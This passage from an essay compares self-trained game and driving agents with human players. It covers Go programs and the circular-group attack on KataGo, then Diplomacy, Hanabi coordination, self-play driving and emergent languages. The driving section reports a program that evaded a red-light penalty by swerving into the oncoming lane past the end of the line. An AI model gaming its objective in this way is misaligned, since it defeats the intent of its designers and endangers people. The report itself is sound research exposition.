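The answer also depends on which era's players the programs are compared with. Some openings that were common in Japan for hundreds of years have almost disappeared. Beheim points out that professionals in 2016 may not have found AlphaGo's play revolutionary, but professionals a century earlier would have.

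### Why agreement after 2017 is not independent

Professionals began copying the programs almost at once. By April 2017, according to Baker and Fan, at least one had tried AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion in an official game, and Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, had won a tournament game with AlphaGo's new line in the Magic Sword, a famously complicated joseki. If a professional and a program play the same corner sequence today, the most likely explanation is that both got it from a common source.

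Players did more than memorise, though. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to judge 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's first choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%, even in replies to an opponent who had just left KataGo's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would not help. The study defines quality by KataGo's evaluations, so it may partly measure how closely players' moves had come to match those evaluations.

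Shin and colleagues also found that players began to leave previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. This is compatible with the narrowing that Choi and colleagues found, because a move can be new to the historical record and very popular among today's players.

A professional who understands why a machine's move works still got the idea from the machine. The move's survival in professional play is good evidence that it is sound, since opponents try to punish a bad joseki, but it doesn't show that people would have found the move on their own. The fair comparison for that question is between AlphaGo Zero and professionals who had never seen a strong program play.

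### Circular groups

A person and a program can choose the same moves for different reasons, and the clearest evidence of this in Go comes from KataGo. KataGo learns by self-play, much like AlphaGo Zero, but its designers gave it some extra help. For example, its input marks the stones that a ladder could capture.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own turns in those games, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which loses under the scoring rules KataGo was using. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another adversary.

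The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations per move and was much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million simulations per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99%, and it often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

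The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and amateurs can beat it because they see that the ring is in danger and save it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Winning by ordinary means is far harder. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game in July 2026, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

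KataGo might have seen too few rings during training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this idea and two others. They trained a new adversary against each defended program. In the games below, the defended programs ran 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions with circular groups to its training | 56% |
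| The researchers alternated nine rounds of training the attacker and the defender | 42% |
| The researchers replaced the network with one of a different architecture | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had already faced but failed against variations, such as a ring with a smaller group of stones inside it. A human player who understands one ring can deal with the others almost as easily, but KataGo's training on some rings did not carry over reliably to the rest.

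So KataGo and a professional probably use different methods to tell whether a group is safe. A person can follow the connected stones around the ring and look for empty points next to them, which works for a group of any shape. KataGo's network must use a method that works for nearly every group in ordinary games but not for rings. KataGo's developer proposed that it relies on local patterns that don't extend to large groups. For instance, a method that passes information from stone to stone might go around the ring and count the same empty point twice.

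The third defence replaced KataGo's usual network to test whether its architecture was the cause. The usual network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while the replacement, a vision transformer, can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained the new program from scratch on its own games, and it made the same kind of mistake. The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it when it ran 512 simulations per move.

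Other Go programs share the weakness. Without retraining, the adversary that Wang and colleagues built to beat KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have since used the method successfully against both. These programs learned from separate self-play games, so they did not copy the error from one another. Amateurs avoid the error, so it isn't an inevitable result of the game's rules. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only copies of itself may seldom face an opponent who would exploit the mistake. They can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. In either case, separately trained programs can agree because they share a flaw in how they learn.

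The contest was arguably unfair to KataGo, because the adversary could practise against an opponent that never learned from its losses, and nobody can do that to a person. A similar search might reveal blind spots in people too. That is a good reason not to conclude that human judgment is more reliable overall, but it doesn't explain why amateurs read these groups correctly when KataGo, even after training on similar ones, does not.

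Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, trained probes to predict, from a network's activity, which Go terms a human commentator had used about a position. They tested one network trained to imitate human games and one self-taught network, ELF OpenGo. Each score below is the chance that the probe rates a position whose comment used the term higher than one whose comment did not. Guessing would give 0.5.

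| Term | Network trained on human games | Self-taught network |
|---|---|---|
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Eye (an empty space surrounded by one colour) | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Across all the terms, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the self-taught network carried about as much information about human Go concepts as the one trained on human games. Yet ELF OpenGo is also one of the programs that misjudge circular groups, and players look for eyes when they decide whether a surrounded group can survive. The probe's success on ordinary games did not predict the errors on circular groups.

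## What happens in games where a player must fit in with others?

A program that teaches itself chess or Go can have strange habits and still play well, because a good move works whether or not the opponent expects it. In games where players gain by cooperating, the same kind of training can produce a program that plays very well with copies of itself and badly with people.

### Why two-player games of pure conflict are special

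Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Players in such games lose nothing by having learned different equilibria.

The proof is short. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's result when the first player uses strategy *x* and the second uses *y*. The second player's result is then −*u*(*x*, *y*). If (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) are both equilibria, then

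*u*(*x*₁, *y*₁) ≥ *u*(*x*₂, *y*₁) ≥ *u*(*x*₂, *y*₂) ≥ *u*(*x*₁, *y*₂) ≥ *u*(*x*₁, *y*₁)

The first and third steps hold because the first player can't gain by leaving an equilibrium. The second and fourth hold because the second player, who wants *u* to be small, can't either. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms must be equal. A player therefore gets the same result in every equilibrium, and also when the two players have learned different equilibria.

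An equilibrium strategy also guarantees that, in a balanced game, its user will at least break even on average against any opponent, however unusual. KataGo could lose to the circular-group attack because its strategy was only a very strong approximation to an equilibrium.

The second step of the proof fails when the players want the same thing. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and let *x*₁ and *y*₁ mean left and *x*₂ and *y*₂ mean right. Then *u*(*x*₂, *y*₁) is 0, because the drivers crash, and *u*(*x*₂, *y*₂) is 1. The second driver raises the first driver's score by switching from left to right, a move that would never make sense in a game of pure conflict.

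Adding a third player can cause the same problem even if the scores still add up to zero. Suppose Ann and Ben each decide whether to attack Carl from the north or the south. If they choose the same side, each takes a point from Carl, and if they choose different sides, each loses a point to him. Ann and Ben are in the same position as the two drivers. If Ann learned to attack from the north with one partner and Ben learned to attack from the south with another, they will lose to Carl, even though each played perfectly with their original partner.

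How much this matters depends on the game. The proof above doesn't cover six players, but self-play has still produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out. Poker players mostly compete, and the rules forbid them to team up, whereas Diplomacy players need allies.

### A self-taught Diplomacy player

Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, all seven players write down orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Support works only if it exactly matches what the other unit does. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to work out from earlier moves who is cooperating with whom.

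Facebook's program DORA learns this game much as AlphaZero learns chess, but uses separate networks to propose moves and forecast results. Because everyone moves at once, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium for each turn instead of looking ahead one player at a time. To do this, it takes plausible sets of orders for each player and estimates how different combinations would turn out. It then trains both networks toward the result. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so DORA also changes the orders of a few neighbouring units to look for good sets it has missed.

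Bakhtin and colleagues first tested this method on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules but no possible allies. Top players of the variant could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the official games. DORA still won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, which players consider the harder side. Corrected for luck, its average score was 78%.

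DORA had not found an equilibrium of the two-player game, though. Like KataGo, it lost to a program trained only to beat it, which won 90.5% of the time.

For the seven-player game, the researchers trained DORA again from scratch and tested it against SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games and looked ahead. They also trained a second copy of DORA with a different random seed, and a program that began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play. In each test, one program played with six copies of another. If a game ends in a draw, a player's score is the square of the number of centres it holds, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each.

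| One player | Six other players | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Program started from human games | 0.5% |
| Program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Program started from human games | 2.2% |

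A simple difference in skill can't explain the first two rows, because the lone agent scored less than an equal share in both tests. If either DORA or SearchBot were simply stronger, it should have done well among six copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA had settled into an equilibrium very different from the human one. Equilibria can differ in, for example, which of two allies attacks and which supports. Either arrangement may work equally well, but only if the allies agree on it.

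The two runs of DORA are even better evidence, because they used the same method and no human games. The agent from each run did badly among copies of the other. Two runs are too few to show how many different equilibria this training might reach, but chance clearly affected which one each run reached.

DORA sometimes did well despite its unusual habits. It scored 22.8%, well above an equal share, against six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker program that imitates human moves. DORA apparently played well enough to make up for fitting in badly, as long as the other players were weak.

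### Keeping a learner close to human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that where cooperation matters, even unlimited computing power doesn't guarantee that a self-taught program will play well with people. There may be many ways to cooperate, and people use only a few of them. For instance, a program that invented its own language would almost certainly not invent English.

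Their solution was to reward the program for winning but penalise it for departing from human play. They first trained a network to predict what people would do, which gives a probability τ(*a*) for each action *a*. Each player *i* then tries to maximise

*ũ*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(π) − λ · *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where *u*ᵢ is the player's expected score given everyone's strategy π. The penalty *D*, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of πᵢ(*a*) log(πᵢ(*a*)/τᵢ(*a*)) over all actions. It is zero if the player chooses each action exactly as often as the human model does, and grows as the two differ.

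The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. If λ is very large, the program simply imitates people, and if λ is zero, it ignores them. In between, once the calculation has settled, the program chooses each action with a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where *Q*(*a*) is the score it expects from that action.

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time. If the two orders lead to equal scores, the program also chooses A 90% of the time, whatever λ is. If B is worth five percentage points more, the program chooses B about 15% of the time when λ is 0.1 and about 94% of the time when λ is 0.01. The program therefore follows the human model when the options are about equally good, but a large enough advantage leads it to choose differently.

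The penalty also keeps the other players in training close to human play, so the usual human order is more likely to get the support it needs. That raises the order's expected score, which makes the program even more likely to choose it.

The researchers called their program Diplodocus. During training, its simulated players drew different values of λ, so some stuck closely to human habits and others mostly tried to win. Diplodocus itself played with a very low value, 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it used 0.01, which made its openings more varied and more human.

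They then held a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. Everyone was anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which one. Participants were paid by the hour, so nobody would gain by colluding. Four programs were entered: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and one trained only to do as well as possible against imitations of people.

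The ranks below cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. They are based on a rating that adjusts for the strength of the other players and the country each participant was given.

| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| Program trained against imitations of people | 6 | 23% | 50 |
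| DORA | 32 | 13% | 50 |

The programs' averages have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people. But its lead over DORA is too large to be due to chance. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so it did about as well as an average participant.

Starting from human data was not enough to keep a program close to human play. One program that began with networks trained on human games and then learned by ordinary self-play became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, whereas Diplodocus-High continued to predict them well as its play improved. Against a mixed group of other programs, Diplodocus-High scored 28%, and the ordinary self-play program, which lacked the penalty, scored 15%.

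### Private signals in Hanabi

Unlike Diplomacy, which mixes cooperation with conflict, the card game Hanabi puts everyone on the same team. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. They try to play cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a hint to tell a partner which of the partner's cards are a given colour or number, but hints are limited, and three mistakes end the game.

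Players can convey more with a hint by agreeing on a hidden meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. The signal is very effective if both players know it, and "red" would have worked just as well.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect with cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. They trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, using three random seeds for each of four slightly different network designs. Agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one pair, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

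To prevent such misunderstandings, Hu and colleagues developed a method called Other-Play. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they pull the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by ordinary self-play learn to pull one of the 1-point levers, but they can't know which one a stranger has learned to pull. If both choose at random among the nine, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. Only the 0.9 lever differs from all the others, so a sensible pair would both pull it.

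Ordinary self-play looks for a pair of strategies with the highest expected score *J*(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

E[*J*(π¹, φ(π²))]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and E means the average over all such relabellings. In Hanabi, the relabellings are the ways to rearrange the five colours, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) puts their number at 5! = 120. In practice, each agent sees the colours shuffled in its own way in every training game. A signal that depends on one particular colour then fails most of the time, so the agents don't learn it.

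Hu and colleagues tried Other-Play with and without an extra training task, in which the agent learned to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard, or neither.

| Training method | With own partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

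Other-Play barely lowered the agents' scores when they played with their own partners. It did not remove arbitrary signals that keep their meaning when the colours are shuffled. One agent, for example, used the rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card".

Other-Play also needs someone to supply the relabellings, which may be hard to find in other games. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a broader set of symmetries instead. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoid symmetries by training a series of agents, each learning to play with the one before. Hu and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training the whole series at the same time.

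### Do agents that agree with one another also agree with people?

Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi once with an Other-Play agent and once with a self-play agent. The members knew the game but weren't experts. Two people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent, so that both agents faced the same decks. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three, and the same on two.

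Unlike the self-play agents that failed with other machines, the one in this test averaged 20.99 points when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds. So separately trained agents can agree with one another and still be hard for people to play with. Because these agents had the same design, a shared inductive bias may explain much of their agreement.

The Other-Play agent hadn't discovered human conventions either. Hu and colleagues say it used colour hints mainly to tell its partner to keep a card, or to clear up a later number hint. Experienced players don't usually play this way, but they can easily understand it. Two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to a famous landmark, because each expects the other to think of it. Other-Play assumes that players share no such background, so it has no way to choose the convention that people would. It does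 better by relying less on arbitrary conventions.

A larger test was more encouraging for independent learners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player games from a Hanabi website. The people in these games followed the H-group conventions, a large set of strategies that the site's players had worked out together. The researchers then measured how well different kinds of agent played with the stand-ins. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they gave a team 0 points if it made three mistakes, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

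| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to play with an imitation of people | the full collection | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 |
| Trained to play with an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 |
| Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Imitation only | 1,858 | 2.12 |

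Off-belief learning came within two points of the best agent without using any human games. In this method, an agent first learns to interpret its partner's actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns only the literal information from a hint. Later stages of training build further meanings on the literal one.

The agent trained by off-belief learning also gave much higher probabilities than the ordinary self-play agent to the moves people made. This suggests that some of the H-group conventions are less arbitrary than they look. If players begin with the literal meaning of a hint, some ways of extending it may be more useful than others. However, the designers chose literal meaning as the starting point, and ordinary self-play did not produce anything similar without it.

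The penalty that worked well in Diplomacy did little for Hanabi agents trained on 1,858 games. The imitation it relied on was very poor, averaging only 2.12 points with the stand-ins, so staying close to it may not have helped much. The same kind of penalty worked well when the researchers used it with the full collection of games to build the stand-ins.

Another idea is to train an agent with many different partners, so that it can't rely on the habits of any one of them. Researchers first tried one such method, fictitious co-play, in Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a Hanabi agent this way with 144 partners from four stages of 36 separate training runs. It averaged 14.01 points with the stand-ins. Ordinary self-play may never have produced the H-group conventions, in which case adding more self-taught partners would not teach the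 agent those conventions.

### Self-taught drivers

Driving seems to be a counterexample. Drivers have to fit in with one another, yet Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a program called Gigaflow to drive in a human-like way without human data. It trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in traffic made up of copies of itself. It set records on three driving benchmarks and scored 0.62 on a measure of realism, ahead of several programs trained on recorded driving. When all the cars were set to drive cautiously, they averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

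That last figure only shows that Gigaflow can drive among copies of itself. The benchmarks better test whether it can fit in with others, but they contain few realistic human drivers. In the two that draw on recorded traffic, the other cars follow a formula that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their reward as minimalistic, but it has nine terms, and several of them describe what good human drivers do.

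| Driving practice | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Driving in the correct direction | The map gives each lane a direction, and the reward favours following it |
| Keeping to the middle of the lane | Reward |
| Stopping at red lights | Penalty for crossing the line |
| Accelerating and braking smoothly | Penalty for exceeding comfortable limits |
| Taking turns when lanes merge | Learned; no term mentions it |
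| Waiting for a gap before turning across traffic | Learned; no term mentions it |

The training maps specified the direction of traffic, so Gigaflow did not have to discover which side of the road to drive on. Some maps were mirrored, which turned right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the program had to learn to follow whatever direction the map gave. The researchers also varied the weights of the reward terms from car to car, and a few cars whose reward gave little weight to direction would drive against the traffic.

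The designers kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training so that the program would learn to stop at them. The program gives less weight to later rewards, so if a red light were long enough, driving through it and taking the penalty would be worth more than waiting.

Learners are more likely to discover taking turns and waiting for gaps on their own. These behaviors help cars reach their destinations without crashing, so a good learner has a reason to find them even if nobody asks for them.

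Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow by training programs on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their reward included no penalty for driving past a stop sign, because the map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs.

The researchers then watched recordings of 117 occasions when their program broke the rule at a stop sign. In 62%, there was no other vehicle to wait for. In another 24%, the program gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and caused a dangerous situation. The program had mostly learned to give way, which prevents crashes, but had no reason to stop at an empty junction.

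Red lights did carry a penalty, but one of the programs found a way to avoid it. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and the program sometimes moved into the oncoming lane and drove past the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. Their programs drove much worse than Gigaflow overall, so a lack of skill may explain some of the other failures, but this one follows directly from how the researchers wrote the rule.

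Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, went further by removing nearly all human guidance from the reward. Their program got 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for crashing or leaving the road. They trained one version on this reward alone and another with an added penalty, like the one in Diplomacy, for departing from a model trained to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving.

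In the tests, each version of the program drove a car through replays of recorded traffic. The version without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of the tests, and the version with human data in 0.7%. A program trained on 52 days of human driving, mainly by imitation, drove more like a human than either version but caused collisions in 1.6% of the tests. The recorded cars could not react to the program's car, so these figures may not hold on real roads.

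Cornelisse and colleagues measured a difference mainly in speed, although the reward alone could in principle have led to driving backwards or on the wrong side of the road. On average, the version without human data was 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver's position, but only 2.4 metres to one side. It finished a trip in 38 time steps, compared with 64 for the version with human data, and it drove through narrow gaps where the other version waited.

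The program had taken roughly the human route but driven it too fast. Its training gave less weight to later rewards, as Gigaflow's did, and nothing in its goal offset this by rewarding patience. The human data may therefore have improved its driving mostly by making up for this gap in the goal, and only partly by determining which of several equally good conventions it followed.

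## Do agents that invent a language invent one like ours?

In Hanabi, separately trained agents gave the same hint different meanings. Researchers have also had neural networks invent whole languages from meaningless symbols. The words in such a language are arbitrary, so the useful comparison with human language is structural. The networks' names for colours balance simplicity and precision much as human colour names do. But networks usually haven't given common things short names, or built messages from reusable parts, until researchers added a pressure that people also face.

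### The signalling game

Most of these experiments use a version of a game that Lewis described in *Convention*:

1. A speaker sees an object and sends a signal.
2. A listener, who can't see which object the speaker saw, receives the signal and picks an object.
3. If the listener picks the right one, both get a reward.

Suppose the objects are a cat and a dog, which come up equally often, and the signals are A and B. The table gives the share of rounds that each pair of strategies gets right.

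| | Listener: A is cat, B is dog | Listener: A is dog, B is cat | Listener: always picks cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker: A for cat, B for dog** | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| **Speaker: B for cat, A for dog** | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| **Speaker: always A** | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two codes work perfectly, and neither is better than the other, just as driving on the left is no better than driving on the right. In the bottom right corner, the speaker always sends A and the listener always picks the cat. This is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing alone, but it is useless.

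With ten objects and ten signals there are 10! = 3,628,800 perfect codes, so we shouldn't expect a network to reinvent the word "dog". But every perfect code gives each object its own signal, so that feature is a forced solution. Larger languages have more structure, and some of it might also be forced.

Nobody tells the speaker what to say, but training makes it more likely to repeat messages that led to a right answer. Training also moves the listener's answers toward the right ones.

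### Messages built from parts

Human languages are compositional, which means you can work out what a phrase means from its parts and how they are put together. Someone who knows "blue square" and "red circle" can understand "blue circle" the first time they hear it.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for this property in a world of 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One network, the questioner, had to report two attributes of an object it couldn't see, such as its colour and shape. The other, the answerer, saw the object but didn't know which attributes the questioner needed. Each sent one symbol per round for two rounds. The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

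| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

In the first version, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, so the networks had no agreed pair for an object they had never seen.

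In the second version, the answerer had twelve symbols, enough for each of the twelve colours, shapes and styles, but the networks didn't give each one its own symbol. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed. The answerer then had 144 ordered pairs of symbols for only 16 possibilities, so the same symbol could mean one thing in the first round and another in the second.

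The language became compositional only when Kottur and colleagues reduced the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could no longer tell the rounds apart, so each answer had to mean the same thing in both. When the questioner asked about colour, for example, 1 always meant blue. Kottur and colleagues made both changes at once, so the results don't show which mattered more. They also allowed exactly three questions for three attributes and four answers for four values, which left little room for any other kind of language.

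The small number of objects may have been part of the problem. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) used objects with two to four attributes and up to 100 values for each. The speaker sent one message of fixed length, and the listener had to name every attribute. When there were enough possible objects, the networks handled new combinations almost perfectly, with no special limit on memory. This was true even when the number of training examples stayed the same, so the improvement came from the variety of objects.

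The languages that handled new combinations well were not necessarily compositional, though. One of the researchers' three measures checks whether each position in a message concerns a single attribute, as in "blue square", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape:

score = (1/*c*) Σ [*I*(*s*ᵢ; *a*₁) − *I*(*s*ᵢ; *a*₂)] / *H*(*s*ᵢ)

Here *c* is the number of positions, and *I*(*s*ᵢ; *a*) is how many bits of information the symbol in position *i* gives about attribute *a*. The symbol gives the most information about attribute *a*₁ and the second most about *a*₂. Dividing by the symbol's entropy *H*(*s*ᵢ), the most information it could carry, keeps the score between 0 and 1. A language scores 1 if every symbol is entirely about one attribute, and 0 if every symbol gives as much information about *a*₂ as about *a*₁.

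Compositionality and success with new combinations were significantly correlated in only 4 of 141 settings. That is roughly what chance would produce, since the researchers tested three measures in each setting, with a 1% risk of a false positive each time. In one typical setting, agents that got more than 98% of new combinations right used languages with compositionality scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

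One of these languages shows how a partly compositional code can work. It used three-symbol messages to describe objects with two attributes. The third symbol mostly gave the first attribute, the second symbol mostly gave the second attribute, and the first symbol helped when the other two were ambiguous. When the researchers scrambled the first two symbols, the listener still got the first attribute right 89% of the time. People similarly use context to work out what an ambiguous word means.

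Compositionality did help when it appeared. Of the languages that scored above 0.5 on this measure, 90% worked for more than four-fifths of new combinations. But networks didn't need it to talk about new things, because they found other ways that worked as well.

### Short words for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be shorter than rare ones. This is Zipf's law of abbreviation, and according to *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (2015), it holds in every language tested. This pattern saves effort because speakers use the short words most.

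Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the reverse in networks, which gave the most common inputs the longest messages. The speaker network had to name 1,000 inputs. The most common input came up 13% of the time, the second most common came up half as often, the third a third as often, and so on. Messages could be up to 30 symbols long, and nearly all were close to that limit.

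The table gives average lengths for an alphabet of 40 symbols, weighted by how often each message is used. The figures for English and Arabic cover the thousand most common words.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |
| Arabic | 3.1 |
| English | 3.7 |
| Networks with a penalty for length | 7.2 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.4 |

To find the cause, the researchers examined networks before training. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages. But in untrained listeners, the long messages that trained speakers used produced more distinct patterns of activity than shorter codes did, so they were easier to tell apart. Speakers also faced no penalty for sending them.

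Chaabouni and colleagues then gave the speaker a reason to be brief by changing the quantity that training reduces:

*L*′ = *L* + α · |*m*|

*L* measures the listener's error, |*m*| is the length of the message, and α sets how much length counts. With α at 0.5, the networks gave common inputs the shortest messages, as human languages do. When α was too large, they failed to learn to communicate. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of this research, reports that Zipf's law also returned when researchers gave the networks built-in biases modelled on how people produce and understand language.

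People, like the networks, seem to prefer longer messages when these take no extra effort. Chaabouni and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial languages that found this preference. The difference between human languages and the networks' languages therefore seems to come from the goal. People want to be understood and to save effort, while the networks' original goal included only being understood.

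However, agreement with Zipf's law is not always a sign of efficiency, because typing at random can also produce it. If the alphabet is small and each new input gets the first unused string typed, common inputs tend to get shorter names. They usually come first and use up the few short strings.

### Names for colours

Colour is the best case for convergence. Languages differ in how many colour words they have and where the boundaries fall, but they may all reflect the same trade-off between simplicity and precision. Having more words lets speakers distinguish more colours, but makes the vocabulary harder to learn and use.

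Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, express the trade-off as a quantity that an efficient language should make as small as possible:

*F* = *I*(*M*; *W*) − β · *I*(*W*; *Y*)

*M* is what the speaker has in mind, *W* is the word and *Y* is the colour. The first term is the language's complexity, the number of bits a word carries about what the speaker has in mind. A language that divides colours sharply into two equally common categories has a complexity of 1 bit, and one with four such categories has a complexity of 2 bits. The second term is accuracy, the amount of information the word gives a listener about the colour. β sets the weight given to accuracy. When β is 1 or less, one word for everything is best, and as β grows, the best system splits colours into more categories.

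The researchers compared this ideal with American English and with 110 languages from the World Color Survey, in which speakers from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour samples. All the languages were nearly as accurate as their complexity allowed. The researchers could also produce artificial systems that resembled the real ones by choosing a value of β for each language.

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had networks name the same samples. The speaker saw one colour and sent one of 1,024 words, which the listener had to use to tell that colour from another. The researchers varied how different the two colours had to be. In all 60 successful games, the networks' naming systems were close to the theoretical limit and about as complex as human ones.

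The networks had enough words to name every sample separately, but they developed simpler systems that caused occasional mistakes. The table's first column gives the share of all colour pairs that are more alike than any pair in the game. The second gives the simplest system the researchers could construct to get every answer right.

| Share of pairs more alike | Complexity needed for perfect success | Networks' complexity | Networks' success |
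|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.39 bits | 2.50 bits | 95.5% |
| 50% | 3.75 bits | 2.68 bits | 98.8% |
| 80% | 3.12 bits | 2.24 bits | 98.8% |

The simplicity seems to come from having to use separate words. When Chaabouni and colleagues let the speaker send blends of words during training, the systems became more complex, and with enough blending they were no longer efficient. Larger speaker networks produced simpler systems, so limited network capacity doesn't explain the simplicity. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues also got near-optimal systems from a different colour game in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020).

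One reason to be careful with this result is that the networks received each colour as coordinates in a space designed to match human vision. The input therefore already encoded which colours look alike to people, and the networks developed only the division into words.

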